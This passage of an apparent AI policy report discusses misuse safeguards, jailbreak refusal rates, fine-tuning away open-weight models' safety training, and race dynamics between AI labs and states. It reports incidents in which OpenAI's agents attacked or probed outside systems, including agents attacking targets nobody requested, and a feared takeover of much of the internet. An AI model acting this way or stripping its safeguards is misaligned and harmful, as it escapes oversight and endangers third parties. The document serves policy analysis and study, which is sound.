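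Classifiers work less well when the same request could serve a good or a bad purpose. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers worked on toxins and venoms largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. Much of their stated purpose was medical, and a classifier that blocked all such work would also block people looking for new painkillers. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

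Such programmes require the provider to know who its users are and keep some record of what they do. The platform in the grant case hid its users' requests by sending them through a service that retained no data. Many hospitals and law firms want the same arrangement for good reasons, so a government that demands better monitoring must decide how much of their confidentiality to give up.

### Reserving dangerous functions for known users

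OpenAI has restricted access in this way for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

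Everyone else gets a version that should refuse such work. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about eight for an even chance of one succeeding. Each attempt also gives the provider a chance to notice the account, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so refusals and monitoring work better together. However, these are OpenAI's own figures from its own set of jailbreaks, and an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it until OpenAI fixes the problem.

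These restrictions also hinder defenders. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and they may slow or stop legitimate security work. An electricity company in the tester group can use the full model to search its software for flaws, but the volunteers who maintain a widely used program may have to wait. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to teams doing defensive work, including on open-source software. A government could help more by publishing criteria for who counts as a defender and paying for the checks, since a company has little commercial reason to vet thousands of small organizations.

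### When the weights are public

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can avoid nearly all of this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A classifier is a separate program, so the user can leave it out. The developer has no account to ban, usually can't see what the model is doing, and can't recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

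The only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model is its training to refuse, because that training is part of the weights. But users can remove it by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a fairly small set of examples. Sastry and colleagues recount that in 2023 researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat for about $200. That model is long obsolete, but Casper and colleagues report that people have since fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. So an attacker can download a model that somebody else has already altered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern.

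Even Z.AI, which develops the GLM models and publishes their weights, accepts much of this. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), writing for Z.AI and the research group Concordia AI, acknowledge that a developer can no longer see how people use a model after releasing its weights and cannot reverse the release. They also argue that, for the largest models, the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of compute and expertise.

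This argument is convincing about attackers who need their own hardware, but less so about those who can rent a model from a hosting company. But a hosting company can run classifiers and ban customers, just as a frontier developer can. Rules for these companies would restore some control over open-weight models, although they would not cover states and anyone else with enough chips of their own.

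The best time to regulate an open-weight model is before its release. Tse and colleagues want developers to set lower danger thresholds for models they intend to publish, since they will have no way to limit misuse afterwards. Casper and colleagues suggest starting with limited access, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. A government could require both, along with tests of a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. But the leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese, so American or European rules would only partly apply to them.

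A ban on publishing weights would also hinder some security work. Defenders can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own machines without sending confidential code to another company, and outside researchers can check the developer's claims about the model. A ban makes the most sense for a model that would give attackers something they can't already get, and only if other developers are unlikely to publish an equally capable model soon afterwards.

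### Safeguards that survive tampering

Researchers are also trying to build safeguards that are harder to remove from the weights, for example by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out biology texts that could help with weapons. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens designed to restore the missing knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as over ten times more resistant than safeguards added after the main training. It reports that the best "unlearning" methods, which try to make a trained model forget something, withstand only several hundred steps.

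This is real progress, but 300 million tokens is very little compared with a full training run, and a state laboratory could easily use more. An amateur would have more trouble, because they would need to find suitable texts and understand enough biology to choose them. Filtering also can't stop users from giving the model documents to read while they work with it.

Casper and colleagues report mixed results from other attempts at filtering. One method took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. Filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. It seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science, and poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language. Nobody knows yet how well it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, since a model must be able to recognise a software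 flaw to help repair it.

It is also hard to say which method is best, because earlier studies used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a shared set of tests to fix this. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. A government could reasonably require developers to filter biological data from models they plan to publish, but it could not yet write a similar rule for cyber skills, because nobody has shown how to remove the dangerous skills and keep the useful ones.

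### Biological models too small for a compute threshold

Some attackers may not need a general model. A specialised model trained on good data can do a single task very well with little compute. AlphaFold 2 did so with about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues can imagine later biological models that identify new pathogens, though AlphaFold 2 itself isn't a weapon.

Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about chips show how small such a project is. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, and they assume that training makes use of 30% of this. A training run of 10²³ operations then takes

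10²³ / (0.3 × 990 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 94,000 chip-hours

or about 39 days on 100 chips. At the $5.60 an hour that they give for a rented H100, the run costs roughly $520,000. A university department could afford this, and 100 chips are far too few to stand out among a cloud company's customers. Running the finished model takes even less, since an attacker might need only a handful of its predictions.

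The US government tried to allow for this in a 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training took more than 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. Even the lower threshold would have missed AlphaFold 2, which used less, and a much lower one would do nothing about models already in circulation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

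There is much less public evidence about how much specialised models would help an attacker than about general chatbots. One of Anthropic's venom cases shows how the two can work together. A researcher used Claude to build a system that generates and improves molecules based on animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines. The same system could produce harmful compounds. A provider may be able to see such a tool being built, but not how people use it afterwards on their own computers. Checks on DNA orders and laboratory equipment therefore matter more here than controls on AI companies.

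### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

A dangerous design is useless to someone who can't carry out the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with that work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots of the time. For eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teachers, and the chatbots' safety classifiers were off.

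Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit, but it can't rule out that chatbots more than doubled the chance of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

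The individual tasks showed some signs of a benefit. 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those with chatbots tended to get further through all the tasks. After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis combining the tasks, which estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the chatbots often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

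Work at a computer gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. AI seems to have helped novices much more with knowing what to do than with doing it by hand. Safeguards against misuse can only withhold knowledge, so they matter most for people who already have the practical skills or can hire someone who has them.

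The laboratory trial is also out of date. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Anthropic now describes its models of that period as "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it has put stronger biological safeguards on them. This is a good reason not to use the 2025 trial as evidence that current models are safe, though it doesn't show that they would help a novice finish the tasks, since Anthropic is talking about experts and about uncertainty in its own tests. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

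### What happens when blocked attackers switch

The benefit of safeguards on hosted models depends heavily on what attackers do after a provider blocks them. Suppose that 100 people want to use AI for an attack and 70 of them try a hosted model. If the providers block 90% of these, they block 63 people. But if half of those then switch to an open-weight model, the safeguards have stopped only about 32. In symbols, the number stopped is

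N × h × b × (1 − s)

where N is the number of attackers, h the share who try hosted models, b the share of these whom providers block, and s the share of blocked attackers who switch. The values are invented, but they show where further effort would help most. Raising b from 90% to 99% would take a great deal of work and stop only three more people. Reducing s from a half to a quarter would stop 16 more. Rules for companies that host open-weight models could therefore achieve more than further improvements to the safeguards of a frontier developer that is already strict.

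The formula counts attackers, not damage. Open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, so an attacker who switches to one may do less harm. If each of the 100 attackers would have done one unit of damage, and those who switch do half a unit, the safeguards prevent about 47 units rather than 32. But the people who give up after a refusal are probably the least determined. State espionage services and criminal groups with money and technical staff will keep going, and if they do most of the damage, stopping 32 of 100 people could prevent much less than a third of it.

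## Reducing the race between AI companies

Turning away suspicious customers costs an AI company money, as do most other precautions. Each company might prefer that all of them took more care, but none wants to do it alone, because its competitors could then release their models first. Since only a few companies are at the frontier, a government might be able to make them all slow down. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this race, and the events of autumn 2026 allow a rough comparison between those models and how real companies behave.

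### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team i has a capability cᵢ, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level sᵢ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability sᵢ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. When μ is large, capability matters more than willingness to take risks.

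Each team values winning the race safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, no team minds who wins, so none has a reason to cut corners on safety. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore tries to overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader prevents this by reducing its own safety to Δ/e. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can be perfectly safe and still win. But if Δ is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader reduces its safety to 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of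 disaster.

Averaging over all the leads that chance might produce gives the expected safety of the winner, provided that e is no larger than μ:

μ / (e(n + 1)) × [1 − (1 − e/μ)ⁿ⁺¹]

When the importance of skill (μ) is 4 and the enmity between teams (e) is 1, the risk of disaster is about 23% with two teams and 45% with five. Halving the enmity between five teams reduces their risk to about 27%, nearly as much as removing three of them would. If skill matters less (μ = 1), the risk is 67% even with two teams.

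Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about capabilities, including their own. Solving the model with μ = 4 and e = 1 gives these risks:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities only slightly improves its chance of winning by taking a little more risk. But if it knows that a rival is just behind, a small cut in precautions can decide the race. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, adds that information can also reduce competition when teams discover they are far apart. The frontier companies are probably too close in capability for this to help much.

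The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other. Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the model is useful for predicting the direction of each effect but not its size.

### Whether fewer companies would help

If additional firms increase the danger, one obvious remedy is to have fewer of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which increases the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

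Firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. When there are more, they still race, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on. A government that limits every firm's chips should therefore expect to delay AGI, but can't assume that it will be safer when it arrives.

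Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, as can limits on resources and ways for firms to commit to caution. But mergers leave the remaining firms with a reason to race, and two teams in the 2013 model still run a 23% risk. Mergers also concentrate power. Getting the existing companies to slow down together would avoid both problems.

### When competitors would slow down voluntarily

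Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, which they can change at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparation, rises at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the chance of disaster generally grows as that capability gets further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

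The outcome depends on λ, a number that summarises how dangerous racing is. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. If λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing isn't stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival doesn't. Between these values, a safe pace and constant racing are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

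In Fudenberg and Koh's example, g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.9, which is between the limits of 0.5 and 1. If two equal firms start at the safety threshold and slow down together to follow it, each earns 0.400 in the model's units, about 16% more than the 0.345 each earns if both race. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns 0.340, about 1.5% less than if both race. Neither firm would gain by breaking an agreement to slow down, so a government could help just by giving each firm confidence that the other will keep it.

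If firms believe the danger is low, confidence that their rivals won't race isn't enough to stop them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care only about their own lost profits, not about harm to others. They may therefore keep racing at a level of danger the public would find intolerable, and then only compulsion would stop them. Faster safety progress makes cooperation easier, but a firm that expects its rival to race may still race.

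Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose cooperating firms develop at half speed (g = 0.5) and keep new models internal for six months before release. A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival can notice. In the middle range of danger, cooperation can survive only if this hidden period is short enough. A firm could therefore benefit from letting outsiders check its unreleased models.

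Information increases risk in the 2013 model, but teams in that model cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and do the same, which discourages cheating. The most useful information may therefore be whether each company is keeping to the agreed pace. An outside evaluator might be able to confirm this without revealing exactly how capable each company's unreleased models are.

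### One careful company and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares restraint by one company with a rule for all of them. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Slower development gives safety research more time but also lengthens the period of danger.

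The three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival makes a laboratory's odds of beating that rival 2.5 times as high. A catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the value of all three.

A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger by enough. (Gan measures danger as a hazard added up over time, so the figures below are not percentage points of probability.) For N racing laboratories, the necessary reduction is

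Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. A common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff accepts the month if the reduction is at least r. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing laboratories require about 8.3%, or 33 times as much as the common rule.

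Three things make up the 8.3%. Ordinary impatience for future profits contributes 0.25%. Another 0.5% comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The contest for the prize contributes the remaining 7.5%. These are the results for different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
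|---|---|---|
| Four laboratories race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| One of three slows to the common rule's pace | differs by laboratory | 57% |
| Two laboratories race | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

When one laboratory slows down, the other two reduce their research only from 50% of compute to 35%. Its restraint achieves about 27% of what the same restraint would achieve as a common rule. In the table, two laboratories that race are far more dangerous than three that obey an unlimited common rule. But most of this advantage comes from the more than four years of extra time that the unlimited rule allows, and a common rule that allows only one extra year is barely better than having one laboratory fewer.

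These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is its judgement of the risk if development proceeds at full speed. In the same example, the group puts the risk at about 40% under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses the 40% to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. If the two inputs are 25% and 10% instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

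Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research and sets κ to produce that result. The contest's 7.5% is therefore whatever the other motives don't explain. Its share of the difference in risk depends on the order of calculation. Removing the contest first reduces the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Removing the hazard externality first reduces the risk to 33%, which leaves 39% of the reduction to the contest. The contest's average share is 65%, or 44% with the lower inputs. The contest probably matters a great deal, but the abstract's figure of "over ninety percent" depends on choices that Gan could reasonably have made differently.

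In the model, the case for any policy of delay also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge grows every month, even if the laboratories do little to encourage it. Without that growth, slower development would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

Complete openness would also end the race in this model. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace. Gan notes that real publications come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. Published findings would also reach attackers, so openness might reduce racing but increase misuse.

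### How people behave in an experimental race

The models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examined what people do. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a participant forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave them a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

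Participants who won or tied risked a setback in proportion to their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

Participants in the 60% and 90% maximum-risk groups chose Unsafe about equally often, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher. The data also did not support their expectation that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

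Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it, with nearly twice the odds in the fullest statistical models. Those who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it later. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two fullest models, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often after both players had chosen Safe (p = 0.048). In the other, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

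Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show how much racing adds to risk-taking. An Unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, whereas an AI disaster would harm many others. The most useful finding for policy is probably that people copied each other. This suggests that visible caution by one company might encourage caution in another, but the result was exploratory and came from a simple game, so a second experiment should test it before anyone relies on it.

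### What the companies did in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August while it strengthened its safeguards, and the Associated Press reported a wider pause in September. Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or probed outside systems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that the whole industry should slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI in a repeating cycle. Second, in the worst of the incidents at OpenAI, a large group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the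 internet within 6 to 12 months.

Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that firms become more willing to slow down when they see more danger (a higher λ), and Amodei had raised his estimate of λ. He also thinks the time gained by slowing down has become more useful. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then.

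The plan in Amodei's first essay has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

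On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five more specific principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also slow progress at the frontier in general and keep AI from building its successors without human involvement. Anthropic had meanwhile postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei said the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

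Competitors did not visibly follow Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. This fits Gan's conclusion that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but it is weak evidence. Google must have begun work on these models well before Anthropic announced its delay, and nobody knows whether Google would have released them sooner without it.

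Anthropic's customers hardly noticed a slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The postponed model would not have reached customers for months anyway. So far, the events show that companies will accept short delays when they are worried, but they don't show that companies will give up a lead.

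### How much time a waiting period would buy

The most precise new proposal is a waiting period. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study the model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

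*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Amodei had written that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The 60-day wait would provide about a sixth to a third of that time.

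The delay is short because engineers continue their research during the wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If all research stopped for 14 days in each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is well below this, as one would expect if most of the work continues.

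Judging the proposal only by how long it delays more capable systems may undervalue it. If safety researchers can use a new model immediately and everyone else has to wait two months, the head start could help safety work catch up even if more capable systems arrived almost as soon as before. The wait would also give evaluators a chance to find a serious fault before the model had influenced its successors. However, much research could count as either safety or capability work, and under Anthropic's voluntary version the company itself decides how to classify it.

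Longer waits would delay superintelligence further. If the delay grew in proportion, a 90-day wait would postpone it by roughly six months. To delay it by a year or two, a government would probably have to limit the research itself, for example by capping the compute companies may use for it. Such a limit would be closer to Gan's common rule, but much more expensive for the companies and harder to defend politically.

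### Turning restraint into a common rule

An agreement already covers the main American developers. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

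The five largest American developers have thus all signed a common text, but it contains no rule that would slow them down. The accord could still make development safer. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25% reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the laboratories respond by racing faster. If a common rule also limits their speed, the risk falls to about 4%. Making the accord's four layers compulsory would therefore help, but it would not replace a speed limit.

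Competition law restricts agreements between competitors, so AI companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. An agreement to delay better products may harm customers just as an agreement to restrict output would. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A law firm that Gan cites says even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

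American law leaves some room for cooperation. The Justice Department's guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint research and standard-setting, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous capabilities is probably easier to justify under this rule than a shared release date. A limit imposed by Congress would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal. Legislators would still have to consider whether the limit protected existing companies from new competitors, a common complaint about such rules.

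Somebody also has to check that companies observe any limit. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider knew the original date for Anthropic's training run or can see when it begins. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so some delay probably took place. But a prospectus is a poor way to enforce a 60-day wait. Under a common rule, a company that secretly continued would gain an even more valuable lead, since its competitors would have paused.

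Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence because they could look at training schedules and at how staff use new models. They would need enough access to notice a secret project. The blogger thezvi reports that companies have so far given evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could specify what evaluators may see and set penalties for companies that mislead them.

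Even a law that works perfectly inside the United States does not apply to developers abroad. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If foreign developers continued at full speed, the 126-day delay caused by a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead, and a delay of one or two years would use up all of it.

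Lifland (2026) concludes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a domestic slowdown can't make the risk very small. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that doing so would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. He proposes that the United States pause its research first, to gain time and show that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If it needs only a few more months, American companies could take that time and probably stay ahead, but if it needs several years, a rule that covers only those companies won't provide enough time.

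## Export controls and the race between states

Export controls on chips can delay Chinese developers in catching up, which would let American companies safely slow down for longer. But the controls can also intensify the race, because China may see them as a hostile act and put more money into its own chip industry. Once China no longer needs foreign chips, the United States can't influence it by offering or withholding them.

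### What a longer lead is worth

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the model of competing laboratories to two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower does its own research at speed a. It also learns from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

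months, if a stays constant. Learning from the leader slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. Gan takes a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project, which implies that about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying.

The leader can spend those 12 months on safety research. With the same very high assumed danger as in Gan's earlier model, a race between the two countries carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces this to 29%. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for tighter chip restrictions, allows a pause of 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24%. Halving the rate of copying allows 15.2 months and lowers it to 18%, but this is a larger cut. A 10% cut in either research speed or copying adds about 0.6 months. Better security at American laboratories may therefore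 be as useful as tighter export controls, and it probably gives China less cause for complaint.

All of this assumes the leading country will use its lead to slow down, but so far the American government has mostly tried to protect its lead. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

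### The argument for staying ahead

Anthropic has made the case for export controls more persistently than most companies. In its scenarios for 2028, it credits American innovation and the controls with giving democracies a substantial lead in compute, and argues that their main task is not to squander it. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Amodei said in an interview with ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's successes in early 2025 made the controls more important. This makes sense if DeepSeek already had the necessary skill, because a shortage of chips would then have been one of the few things holding it back.

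The lead also matters to Amodei's plan for slowing down, which is meant to give developers time for safety work without putting China ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in staying ahead, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. In June 2026 Amodei listed chip controls among earlier measures that "are not enough".

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticises the June essay for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that use export controls to wall themselves off. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that risks as large as those Amodei describes would not stop at the coalition's borders. The objection is sound, because a coalition can delay a dangerous system in China but can't make it safe. The Toda piece proposes a United Nations process on verification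 and an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems, though such a body could do little against the United States or China if either refused to cooperate.

### The argument against racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing to superintelligence risks losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI it builds. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but a loss of control would affect both countries, whichever one wins.

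A race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a government that is falling behind may be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments also cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so two rivals may both believe they would win a war. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack.

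They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American effort to win such a race could lead China to join it. China's aim is difficult to test from outside, because a government that wants chips for ordinary economic growth buys and builds much the same hardware as one that wants superintelligence.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Amodei also fears loss of control, and Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety alone as well as with others. They differ mainly over what China would do if the United States slowed down. A lead is valuable protection if China would carry on at full speed, but trying to extend it may destroy the chance of an agreement if China would slow down too.

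### When both countries would keep an agreement

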